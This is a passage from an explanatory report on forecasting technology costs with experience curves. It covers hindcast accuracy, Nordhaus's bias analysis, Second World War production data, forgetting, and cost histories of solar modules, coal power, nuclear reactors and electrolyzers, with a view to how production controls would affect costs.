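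In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, actual progress at long horizons also tended to be slower than predicted, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. Such a bias would mean that costs reach a regulator's threshold somewhat later than forecast.

### Forecasts made before the outcome

Researchers who test a law on past data already know the outcomes when they choose their methods, so forecasts published in advance are a harder test. Nagy and colleagues published such a forecast for the cost of electricity from home solar systems, based on data from 1977 to 2009. Using Moore's law, they forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

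The prices of large solar plants are not directly comparable with this forecast, which is for residential systems. Farmer and Lafond mention that a developer bid 6 cents in 2014 for a plant in Dubai. Nagy and colleagues put the cost at industrial scale at about two thirds of the residential cost, so that bid corresponds to about 9 cents from a roof in the same place. Costs also vary by location, and solar plants in Germany were producing electricity for roughly 9 to 16 cents in 2013.

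The Dubai price therefore doesn't show that the forecast came true six years early. A fair test would compare the forecast with the unsubsidized cost of electricity from home systems in 2020, in the same dollars and for the same mix of locations as the original data. A result inside the range would be only modest evidence for Moore's law, since the top of the range is four times the bottom. A result outside it wouldn't refute the law, because the limits show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits.

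In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of 2019 costs from models based on Wright's law and Moore's law with those from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys of specialists' estimates. They generated the model forecasts after the outcome was known, using only the data available in various earlier years, but the experts had made their predictions beforehand.

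CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, lists the six technologies in its summary *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyzer. The forecasts covered at most ten years. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

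The models still underestimated progress. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research center CMCC, reports that the median forecasts from both models and experts were higher than the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by market and social forces. If so, the errors were not independent, because the same policies and forces could have lowered several costs together. Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts were slightly too optimistic, so a forecaster can't correct both errors by always moving the predicted date in the same direction.

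Other expert forecasts from this period were also too cautious. Wind costs fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than specialists had predicted in a 2015 survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports a new survey from 2020, in which the expected costs for 2050 were half those in the earlier survey. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which predicted that battery packs would cost around 100 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price they reached in 2024.

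The same paper on trucks recommends a learning curve instead. In past data, battery costs fell by 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grew by 60 percent a year. The paper combines the two trends to forecast a cost of 27 dollars in 2050. But a fall from 100 to 27 dollars takes only four doublings, or about six years at 60 percent growth, so the 2050 date makes sense only if growth slows drastically. The learning curve's close fit doesn't show when growth will slow, and a regulator who used the curve would have to choose between a threshold around 2030 and one around 2050.

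Models also depend on past data, which a new technology may not have. Sievert and colleagues proposed asking experts about features they can judge well, such as how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer, and using the answers to assign a learning rate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that in a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This is encouraging, although wide ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs than narrow ones.

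### The technologies missing from the tests

All of these tests over-represent technologies that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a strong sample bias, because their database consists of experience curves that other researchers had already published. Few people collect ten years of cost data on a product that never found a market, and a product that manufacturers abandoned after three years could not have met the entry rules. Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and concedes that all had achieved some success.

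Many of the records also come from one source and period. The Boston Consulting Group, which promoted the experience curve, published much of the chemical data in a 1972 book. Those series stop just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of the industry's raw materials, so the hindcasts for these products mostly cover a long expansion with cheap oil.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by removing 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs had shown no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by about 13 percent a year in their data. Lafond and colleagues then started from the 53 technologies that remained.

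This step used information that forecasters would not have had at the time. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power in its early years could not have excluded it because it would later become more expensive. The error formula therefore describes technologies that had improved over their whole record. Farmer and Lafond dropped Brazilian ethanol because its price was so volatile that an average fall of 5 percent a year could have been due to chance, yet Alberth presents it as one of the few large renewable energy technologies to become competitive.

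To check whether a few products were driving their results, they discarded half of the 53 technologies at random, repeated this 10,000 times and found that errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way. That makes the formula more credible for technologies like those in the sample, but the sample included only successful technologies, so the check can't show how well the formula works for those that failed.

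The bias is less serious for a capability whose cost has already fallen steadily for decades, because it resembles the technologies in the tests. It is more serious when a government restricts a new technology, because the formula gives only a small chance that the technology will never become cheap, and that estimate is probably too low.

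## Whether making more causes costs to fall

Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's in the hindcasts, but that doesn't show that making more units lowers their cost. Sahal's identity shows that outside progress can produce the same straight line. Falling costs may also increase output, because cheaper products sell more. In either case, cutting output would mean fewer units but wouldn't delay the date when the cost reaches the threshold.

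### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what a regression reports when learning, outside progress and price-driven demand all operate at once. Cost follows the combined law described earlier:

m = vr + h

where v is the true experience exponent and h the exogenous trend. Price moves in step with cost. Output, and with it experience, grows at a rate

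r = εm + a

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The term a is autonomous growth in demand, which comes from rising incomes and population and would occur even at a constant price. Each equation contains the other's result, because lower costs raise output and higher output lowers costs. Solving them together gives

m = (h + va)/(1 − εv)

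r = (a + εh)/(1 − εv)

An analyst who fits Wright's law alone measures the ratio of the two:

w = m/r = (h + va)/(a + εh)

In Nordhaus's example, progress outside the industry lowers cost by 1 percent a year, demand would grow by 4 percent a year at constant prices, and the price elasticity of demand is 1. If producers learn nothing, output grows by 5 percent a year, with one point of that coming from the falling price. The regression then gives an exponent of 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13 percent even though no learning took place.

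If the true exponent is 0.25, cost falls by about 2.7 percent a year and output grows by 6.7 percent. The regression then gives an exponent of 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24 percent instead of the true 16 percent.

Subtracting the true exponent from the measured one gives the bias:

w − v = h(1 − εv)/(a + εh)

If there is some outside progress, the measured exponent is too high whenever the elasticity times the true exponent is below 1. Nordhaus's text reverses this inequality, but his formula and both his examples require the product to be below 1. If the product is above 1, the model has no steady growth, because each price cut would raise sales enough to cause a still larger price cut.

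The formula also shows that buyers' response to price does not bias the estimate by itself. If h is zero, the regression returns v exactly, whatever the elasticity. The bias arises when outside progress lowers the price. In the extreme case, with no learning and no autonomous growth, the measured exponent is 1/ε, which reflects only how buyers respond to price.

This error can lead a regulator to greatly overestimate how long controls will delay a fall in cost. Suppose the true exponent is 0.25 and controls halve the growth of experience from 6.7 to 3.3 percent a year. Without controls, cost would halve in 26 years. A forecaster who trusts the measured exponent of 0.4 expects the controls to stretch this to 52 years, a delay of 26 years. But outside progress continues, so cost falls by 1.8 percent a year and halves in 38 years, a delay of 12 years.

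Nordhaus then tried to separate the two effects in real data. For American business outside farming from 1948 to 2007, a regression on time alone gave productivity growth of about 1 percent a year, and a regression on experience alone gave an exponent of 0.28. When he included both in one regression, the exponent rose to 2.15. To match the observed growth, outside progress would then have to lower productivity by about 7 percent a year.

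He found the same instability in 34 separate industries. Without a time trend in the regression, only four industries had exponents in the range he considered realistic (0 to 0.5), and the average exponent was 2.1. Adding a trend changed the estimates so much that they had almost no correlation with the original ones (0.009). Steady growth in experience explains this instability, so the results don't show that learning is absent.

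Nordhaus was concerned with models of energy and climate policy, which choose technologies by their cost. In these models, each unit made today lowers the cost of later units. If the modeler assumes a learning exponent of 0.2 when none of the decline in cost comes from production, the model underestimates the full cost of another unit by 39 to 51 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent. Subsidies then look better than they are. Restrictions also look more effective than they are, because the model wrongly assumes that limiting production slows the decline in cost.

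### War production as an experiment

To separate learning from the passage of time, researchers need output that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond and colleagues used American military production in the Second World War. US defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of events in Europe and the Pacific. In 1940 officials awarded contracts using 12 criteria, including price. By March 1942 they used only three, with speed of delivery first and price no longer included.

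Demand depended somewhat on cost. Officials could favor the cheaper of two similar planes, and an efficient supplier could hope for repeat orders. But most factories were working near their limits, so the government had little freedom to choose based on cost.

The end of the buildup was as useful to the researchers as its beginning because output climbed steeply, leveled off in 1943 and 1944, and then fell, so experience did not grow at a constant rate. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943, four months after production began, and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling. This is evidence against Goddard's idea that cost depends on current output, although a time trend would explain it as well as experience does.

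One product isn't enough evidence, so the study pooled hundreds of them in three datasets. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft at particular plants, 23 are for Ford products such as jeeps and tank engines, and five are for ships. The second covers 523 products, from bombers to clothing, and gives each product's cost early in the war and late in the war. Greenwald found those costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third contains monthly price indices for contracts placed by the War Department and its branches.

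For the labor and contract data, the main regressions relate each month's change in log cost to that month's change in log experience. The constant is the exogenous trend, the fall in cost expected in a month when experience doesn't grow. For the products, which each have costs for only two dates, the regression uses the change between those dates and the number of months separating them.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Growth of experience per month | Experience exponent | Exogenous trend per month | Exogenous share of the fall |
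|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.217 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.055 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.106 | 0.4% | 54% |

In the labor data, for example, experience accounts for about 4.4 percentage points (0.217 × 20.1) of the monthly fall, and the trend accounts for the other 2.2. The three exponents correspond to learning rates of 14, 4 and 7 percent, all below the 20 percent that forecasters often take from the aircraft industry.

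The shares come from the 2020 working paper. In the 2022 journal version, Lafond and colleagues describe the two effects as having "roughly similar proportions". *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2021) repeats the 33 percent figure for labor. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of the published finding, and the 60 and 54 percent figures are best treated as the working paper's estimates.

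These shares depend on how fast experience was growing. If experience in the labor data had grown by 2 percent a month instead of 20, with the same exponent and trend, the exogenous share would have been 84 percent. A forecaster should therefore carry over the exponent and the trend separately, and calculate the share for the growth rate in the new case.

The wartime trend of 0.4 percent a month is also suspiciously fast. It amounts to about 5 percent a year, five times what Nordhaus considered typical in peacetime, and the trend in labor hours is over 20 percent a year. Some of this progress probably came from the war effort itself, through federal research, new factories and methods that spread from one industry to another. Such progress did not depend on how much of any single product was made, but it did depend on the mobilization as a whole. A control on one product would therefore not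 affect it, but a control on an entire sector might slow it.

Lafond and colleagues looked for this kind of spillover by adding total war production to the regressions. The results conflicted across datasets, so the question remains open.

### How firm the wartime estimates are

The estimates depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which nobody recorded product by product. Lafond and colleagues estimated it from histories and official statistics. American firms had built about 62,000 aircraft before the war and built 296,000 during it, so they assumed that prior experience with every aircraft model equaled 21 percent of its wartime output. For trucks the figure was 199 percent. For radar it was close to zero, since only 22 sets had existed anywhere before 1940.

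Errors of a factor of two in these corrections barely change the conclusions. If true prior experience in the contract data were 20 times smaller, the trend would explain the whole decline, but an error that large in every category is unlikely. The highest plausible exogenous share in the working paper is about 70 percent.

The statistical method makes more difference. When the study compared levels of labor hours instead of monthly changes, the trend shrank to 0.4 percent a month and was no longer clearly different from zero. When it allowed a month's delay between making a unit and learning from it, the exponent fell by half and the trend rose to 3.6 percent a month, more than half of the total decline. So even for labor, the best of the three datasets, one third is a central estimate, and the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

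The contract-price result is the weakest. The main regression assumes that all branches of the War Department shared one exogenous trend. When each branch is allowed its own trend, the estimated effect of experience is nearly zero, with a coefficient of 0.004 and a standard error of 0.083. That standard error is too large to rule out the original estimate, so the data are consistent with both ordinary learning and none. The labor result barely changed when branches were allowed separate trends, with an exponent of 0.21.

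The effect of experience also differs widely between products. In the separate regressions for the services that bought medical and chemical supplies, including a trend reversed the sign of the effect. The study had to exclude the Quartermaster, which bought clothing and other common goods, from its pooled regression because those prices rose during the war. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a government should check whether experience and cost have been linked in the past for a particular product before trying to use that link. The same advice applies to a government that wants to keep a cost high.

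Finally, factories mostly built fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing's Seattle plant built 6,981 B-17 bombers in several versions, but the company had settled on the basic design after the first 134. The Army fitted weapons and made other changes at separate modification centers. This makes the cost data unusually clean, but also less comparable to data on solar panels or memory chips, where each generation replaced the last and much of the progress came from redesign.

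### Machines, pressure and forgetting

A different objection comes from studies of individual plants. Even where a plant's costs fell as it produced more, the cause may have been something other than its cumulative output, and the effect of cutting production depends on what the cause was.

Liberty ships were cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labor hours per ship to learning by workers and organizations. Thompson later assembled better records of the yards' capital. As Lafond and colleagues recount, he found that the effect of learning had been largely overestimated and that most of the gain in output per worker came from additional equipment.

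If Thompson is right, a cut in orders would not undo the gains, because the yards would still have the cranes and welding machines. Further gains would depend on whether the yards kept investing. A regulator could then slow the fall in costs more by restricting equipment than by capping the number of ships, as under the "Arrow's law" described earlier. Bahk and Gort's 1993 study of manufacturing plants supports this view. The effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed once they accounted for the age of each plant's equipment. Part of what looks like an exogenous trend may therefore come from improvements built into new machines, which a control on machinery could block.

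Mishina also took capital into account in his study of Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle, but he rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. According to Lafond and colleagues, his reason was that productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, even though each new bomber still added to the cumulative total.

On this account, cutting production holds back cost declines more than Wright's law predicts, because improvement stops instead of slowing down. Lafond and colleagues report that his finding does not generalize to their data, and Ford's armored car is a clear counterexample, but plants may well differ in this respect.

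Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, re-examined the wartime aircraft industry with a stricter test of cause and effect. The plants that had built the most aircraft by May 1945 were already more productive than the others 16 months earlier. The government had presumably sent orders to plants that could deliver, so at least part of the learning curve reflects productive plants getting more orders, rather than plants becoming productive by building more aircraft.

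To get around this, Ilzetzki predicted each production line's orders from the output of all *other* lines making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or trainers. Military strategy determined the balance between types. In August 1943, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their fighters. The loss entrenched the view that bombers needed escorts, a reason to order fighters that was unrelated to how efficiently any factory made them.

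A 1 percent rise in demand increased output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total productivity, which also accounts for capital, rose by a similar amount, so new buildings and machines don't explain the gain. In plants that were already running long shifts when the war began, the gain in output per hour was about 60 percent larger than in other plants, and the gain in total productivity was about twice as large.

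Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant without spare capacity can't meet a new order just by adding a shift, so it has to find a better way of working. Before the war, manufacturers built aircraft almost by hand and considered assembly lines too expensive for small peacetime orders. Under pressure, they adopted line production, sent work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. The version Ilzetzki published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 reports the same mechanisms.

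A restriction's effect on the incentive to improve production depends on whether it reduces demand or capacity. In the model in Ilzetzki's 2024 appendix, the savings from a new method grow with demand relative to capacity, so plants have less reason to improve when orders fall. But a control that denies producers machines or materials while their customers still want the product lowers capacity without lowering demand. Under the model, that would increase the incentive to find better methods, so the control could speed up the progress it was meant to slow. This is an extrapolation, because Ilzetzki studied surges in demand, not shortages of equipment.

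The wartime study by Lafond and colleagues appears to contradict Ilzetzki's, though both used monthly aircraft records from the same war. Lafond and colleagues found that current output had a negligible effect once the regression included time and experience, while Ilzetzki found that the effect of experience was very brief once the regression included current output. But Ilzetzki also controlled for the previous six months of production, which removes much of the variation in experience, and could isolate changes in current demand more convincingly than changes in accumulated output. Ilzetzki does not present the result as a rejection of learning by doing and notes that it would also fit a plant that learns and then quickly forgets.

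In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard analyzed cost data from a commercial aircraft maker and found them inconsistent with the rule that unit cost must fall as cumulative production rises. A model in which a firm's experience is lost over time fit the data much better. Ilzetzki reports the rate of loss as about 5 percent a month, which compounds to 46 percent a year.

To see what this does to Wright's law, replace cumulative production with usable experience, E:

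E(this month) = 0.95 × E(last month) + output this month

At constant output, E stops growing once it equals 20 months of production, because the monthly loss then equals the monthly output. Unit cost stops falling too, whereas under Wright's law it would keep falling slowly forever. If output halves and stays there, E gradually falls to half its former level. With an exponent of 0.32, unit cost ends up 25 percent higher than before the cut. If production stops altogether and restarts after a year, unit cost at the restart would be about 22 percent higher than before the stop.

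The records of a growing industry would not show this forgetting. When output grows at a constant rate, usable experience grows at the same rate, and cost follows the same straight line it would if nobody forgot anything. An analyst could fit Wright's law to decades of such data and still be badly wrong about costs in the first year of a restriction.

A rate estimated from one maker of airliners may not apply elsewhere. In the wartime labor data, Lafond and colleagues found that the best-fitting rate of forgetting was even faster, at 9 percent a month. Including forgetting hardly improved the fit, but it raised the exogenous share from 33 to 46 percent. Forgetting plausibly also matters less where firms keep their knowledge in drawings, software and machines than where they keep it in a workforce they may have to lay off, though these studies did not test this.

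### Why evidence on cuts is thin

These researchers disagree about whether unit cost would keep falling slowly, stay the same, or rise after production is cut. They still disagree because almost all the data come from periods when production was growing.

The Second World War is the best natural experiment available, but total output fell substantially only in 1945, near the end of the records. The regressions by Lafond and colleagues fit a single exponent to growth and decline together, so they assume that cutting output reverses the effect of raising it. The regressions that test the effect of current output also leave out months in which a plant produced nothing, which are the closest thing in the data to a complete halt and where forgetting would be easiest to see.

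Peacetime military procurement is another possible source of evidence, because governments often stretch out or shrink their orders. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) compared cost models on what they describe as the largest military dataset yet used to do so. A model that includes the production rate did better than the traditional learning curve. This suggests that unit cost can rise as soon as the rate falls, perhaps because a plant spreads its fixed costs over fewer units. That increase would last only as long as the low rate did, so it would delay a technology from becoming cheap for less time than an equal increase caused by lost experience, which producers would have to rebuild.

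Even good evidence on military cuts would not fully show how a restriction affects costs. When the war ended, factories lost their orders because the customer no longer wanted the product. A restriction usually leaves willing customers, who give producers outside its reach a reason to expand. Much of the effect on costs then depends on how well firms learn from one another. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow that found strong spillovers between memory-chip makers in different countries, while a study of wartime shipyards by Argote and others found only mild ones between yards. In an industry like memory chips, a cut in one country's output might deprive foreign rivals of some knowledge they would have picked up from it, but they would gain their own experience by filling the orders it no longer could.

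## Cost histories in energy, manufacturing and biotechnology

Hindcasts that pool dozens of products show how large forecast errors usually are, but explaining why a particular cost fell, rose or stopped falling requires the histories of single technologies. Wright's law would have forecast the cost of solar modules better than Moore's law. Forecasts of falling costs for nuclear reactors would usually have been wrong. In DNA sequencing, a new kind of machine made the past cost trend useless for forecasting.

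### Solar modules

The cost of solar modules, which are sealed panels of silicon cells, fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt of capacity between 1980 and 2012, in 2015 dollars. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked out how much each change in the product and the factory contributed to this decline. They used an equation for the cost of a module rather than a correlation between cost and output. The equation adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the plant, then divides by the power of the modules that pass inspection. Plant costs per module fall by about 17 percent with each doubling of plant size.

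Because many of these quantities changed at once and multiply one another, the contribution of each is not obvious. Kavlak and colleagues multiplied the change in the logarithm of each quantity by an average of the costs it affects. If a cost goes from C₁ to C₂, the average they used is

(C₂ − C₁)/(ln C₂ − ln C₁)

which makes the contributions add up exactly to the total fall. Module efficiency, for example, rose from 8 to 13 percent between 1980 and 2001, a change of 0.49 in its logarithm. The costs it affected averaged about $12.30 per watt, so efficiency accounts for about $6 of the $25 fall in that period.

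They then assigned each change to research, economies of scale or learning by doing.

| Change | Assigned to | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | Research | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | Half research, half scale | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | Chip industry, then scale | 18% | 3% | 16% |
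| Less silicon per wafer | Research | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | Research | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | Scale | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer rejects | Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | Other | −5% | 4% | −4% |

Over the whole period, research accounts for 59 percent of the fall in cost, scale for 22 percent and learning by doing for 7 percent. These shares are based on the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. Wright's law and Moore's law concern percentage falls, which were more evenly split between the two periods. Weighting the periods by percentage fall gives research about 54 percent, scale about 30 percent and learning by doing still 7 percent.

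The figure for learning is weak evidence against Wright's law because it depends on a narrow definition. Kavlak and colleagues counted only small improvements from repeating routine production, and they acknowledge that such learning may also have helped with wafer size and silicon use. More importantly, a growing market funds larger plants and companies' own research. Market growth explains about 60 percent of the fall in cost if companies did half of the effective research, and roughly a third if their research achieved nothing. At most about 23 percent came from developments outside the solar industry, such as cheaper silicon from chipmakers.

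Wright's law can therefore describe costs in a growing market fairly well, even if workers on the production line learned little. The source of the savings matters when producers cut output, because savings from research would remain but savings from large plants might not. In 2012 plant costs made up 35 percent of the total cost of a module. Under the formula used by Kavlak and colleagues, halving the size of every plant would therefore raise the total by about 7 percent, an increase that Wright's law cannot predict.

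Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This weakens any claim about what would have happened with a smaller market, because a restriction might or might not have prevented a crucial meeting. The arithmetic still holds as a description of what did happen.

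Growth in demand can also raise costs, as happened with solar cells in the 2000s. Before 2000, chipmakers used more than 80 percent of the world's purified silicon, and solar manufacturers mostly bought the wafers that chipmakers rejected. Around 2006, solar demand for silicon overtook chip demand. Silicon ran short from 2005 to 2008 and its price surged, and McNerney and colleagues report that solar cells became more expensive as a result. Because experience was growing quickly in those years, Wright's law would have predicted a particularly fast fall in cost.

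Silicon producers responded to the shortage by building new capacity, and by 2012 silicon was cheaper than in 2001. A forecaster who started from the price at the height of the shortage and treated the shock as permanent, as Lafond and colleagues did in their hindcasts, would have been too pessimistic. Fitting a line through all the earlier prices would have worked better.

Over the longer period, Wright's law gives the better forecast. Module costs fell by about 9 percent a year between 1980 and 2001. Extending that trend gives $1.46 in 2012, when the actual cost was $1.08, and does not reach $1.08 until 2015. World solar capacity grew from between one and two gigawatts at the end of 2001 to about 100 at the end of 2012, or about six doublings. At a learning rate of 20 percent, six doublings reduce the 2001 cost of $4.08 to $1.07. The close match is partly luck, since half a doubling more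 or less would change the forecast by about 11 percent. Wright's law did better because capacity growth accelerated, but to use it, a forecaster in 2001 would have had to predict roughly sixtyfold growth.

### Raw materials as a floor

The silicon shortage was temporary, but some products depend on a raw material whose price never falls for long, which limits how cheap they can become.

McNerney and colleagues found that the cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States fell by 90 percent between 1902 and 1970. More than half of the fall came from plants turning more of the coal's heat into electricity. The earliest plants converted less than 3 percent of the heat, and by about 1960 the average was 32 to 34 percent. It stayed there because the steam cycle in a typical modern plant has a theoretical limit of around 46 percent and each further gain required expensive materials.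 From then on, fuel costs followed the price of coal, rising by 70 percent between 1970 and 1974.

McNerney and colleagues call this a fluctuating floor. If F is the cost of the raw material in each unit, Wright's law applies only to the rest:

C = F + (C₀ − F)(Z/Z₀)^(−w)

Suppose a product costs $100, of which $10 is a fixed cost for raw material, and the learning rate on the remaining $90 is 20 percent. If the whole cost fell at that rate, it would reach $12 after nine and a half doublings of cumulative production. With the $10 floor, reaching $12 takes 17 doublings, or about 190 times as much production, and the cost never reaches $10. Moore's law has the same problem, since replacing production with time in the formula does not change the floor, F.

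A cost floor is hard to predict from past data because the line on a logarithmic graph is still almost straight when raw materials are a tenth of the cost. A regulator can predict the floor better from a list of what goes into each unit, especially if the threshold cost is close to the cost of the materials.

Engineers can also lower the minimum cost set by a material by using less of it. Solar manufacturers cut wafers from 500 to 180 micrometers thick and wasted less silicon in sawing, so the silicon needed for a given area of wafer fell by 84 percent between 1980 and 2012. Silicon's share of the module's cost fell from 37 to 14 percent. Coal plants could no longer reduce the coal they burned per unit of electricity once their efficiency stopped rising.

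### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a cost that rose with experience. Costs rose even in France, where they should have fallen. One state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in large batches of standard design, and the country built 58 pressurized water reactors, the most common type, by 2000. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) calls this rise in costs "negative learning by doing".

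*An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimates reactor costs from France's yearly spending on construction, because Grubler had no costs for individual reactors. Estimating how much of that spending went to the reactors being built at the time required assumptions about how spending on a reactor rises and falls during construction. The central estimate rose about 3.4-fold, from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in the mid-1970s to 14,500 for the last four reactors, in 1998 francs. Grubler tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and the increase was similar across the plausible ones.

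Grubler attributes much of the rise in French reactor costs to design changes. The first reactors followed an American design, which French manufacturers built under license from Westinghouse. EDF then moved to larger reactors, expecting economies of scale, but more complex building sites canceled the savings. The last series used a new French design. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last. Costs may still have fallen for repeated copies of one design while each new design raised the average.

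Wright's law fits this history poorly, even if its sign is reversed so that costs rise with experience. The fleet grew by the largest percentages in the early years, and new orders slowed abruptly after 1981, so the cost increase should have slowed too. Instead it quickened slightly, from about 5 percent a year between 1974 and 1984 to about 6 percent between 1984 and 1990. A simple time trend would have done better. Extending the 5 percent increase from 1984 gives about 9,400 francs in 1990, against Grubler's estimate of 10,000. But a forecaster would have had to accept that costs were trending upward, and EDF's planners did not accept this when they ordered larger reactors to save money.

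Other researchers dispute that rising costs are typical. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus (not the economist William Nordhaus) assembled a much larger dataset. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the same title. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and they fell continuously in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

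Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, answered that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that the South Korean figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. They also rejected the French figures, which came from a state audit. They said the audit left out 10 billion euros of construction costs. Grubler was defending an earlier estimate on this point, but the missing 10 billion would be only 12 percent of the corrected total, so the omission by itself doesn't settle whether French costs tripled. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused several things, including the trend in actual costs and the gap between a reactor's estimated and final cost.

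The two sides also disagree about interest. Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, and Koomey and colleagues say this hides the effect of delays. At 7 percent interest, with money borrowed for half the construction period on average, interest adds about 18 percent to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months to build and 37 percent to one that takes 126. Doubling the construction time therefore raises the total cost, including interest, by roughly 16 percent, far less than the increase Grubler found.

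China has since provided a second example of falling costs. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected Chinese nuclear construction costs from public sources in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* and found that they halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. From the 1960s to the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. Liu and colleagues credit the fall in China mainly to domestic firms replacing imported parts, some of which they could make for half the price. Stable rules and cheap state finance also helped.

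China's reactor costs only weakly support Wright's law. The country built most of its 58 reactors after costs had fallen and levelled off, so the largest gain in experience brought little further saving. A country can also replace imports only once for each part. China's experience is still an important precedent for controls, because it suggests that a newcomer can start from a foreign design and make the parts more cheaply than it could buy them.

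*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) cites positive learning rates for nuclear reactors of 2 to 15 percent, depending on the country and design. It also finds that published cost projections for nuclear fusion plants, which do not exist yet, imply learning rates above 30 percent. A forecaster who used such a figure would be assuming that fusion will have at least twice the learning rate of the best fission programs.

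### Why parts of one product learn differently

Koomey and colleagues attribute the contrast between the cost histories of solar and nuclear power to where the work happens. Factories make solar panels by the million and ship them anywhere, while construction crews build each reactor on its own site, under local rules, over many years. Many products combine both kinds of work, so a single learning rate for the whole product can be misleading.

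*The structure of technological learning*, by Atouife and Jenkins, examines this problem for electrolyzers. A hydrogen plant needs a stack, which splits the water, as well as supporting equipment such as compressors, and design and construction work on the site. Atouife and Jenkins assumed a learning rate of 20 percent for stacks, because they are made in factories, and only 10 percent for the rest. They based these rates on experience with other technologies, chiefly solar power, because electrolyzers are too new to have reliable rates of their own.

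The parts whose costs fall more slowly eventually make up most of the total cost. Suppose a plant costs $100, with $40 for the stack and $60 for everything else. With each doubling of cumulative production, the stack gets 20 percent cheaper and the rest gets 10 percent cheaper, so the cost of the whole plant at first falls by 14 percent. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take between 30 and 31 doublings. But the stack soon becomes a tiny part of the total, and the overall decline slows to about 10 percent per doubling. The hundredfold fall then takes about 39 doublings, which requires making more than 300 times as many plants as a steady 14 percent decline would. The same slowdown happens under Moore's law if the parts get cheaper at different yearly rates.

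The parts of a technology may also get cheaper through experience gained in different places. A better way of coating a membrane is useful in any factory and can spread through licenses, joint ventures, machinery and staff who change jobs, but knowing how to get a permit in Texas helps little in Bavaria. Solar power shows both patterns. Germany paid high early prices for solar modules, which other countries then bought cheaply, but installing panels on roofs still costs much more in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

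In the electrolyzer study, if learning is local, the United States would need to build about 54 gigawatts of its own plants to get the cost of everything except the stack down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning is global, about 189 gigawatts worldwide would be enough, and other countries could build most of it.

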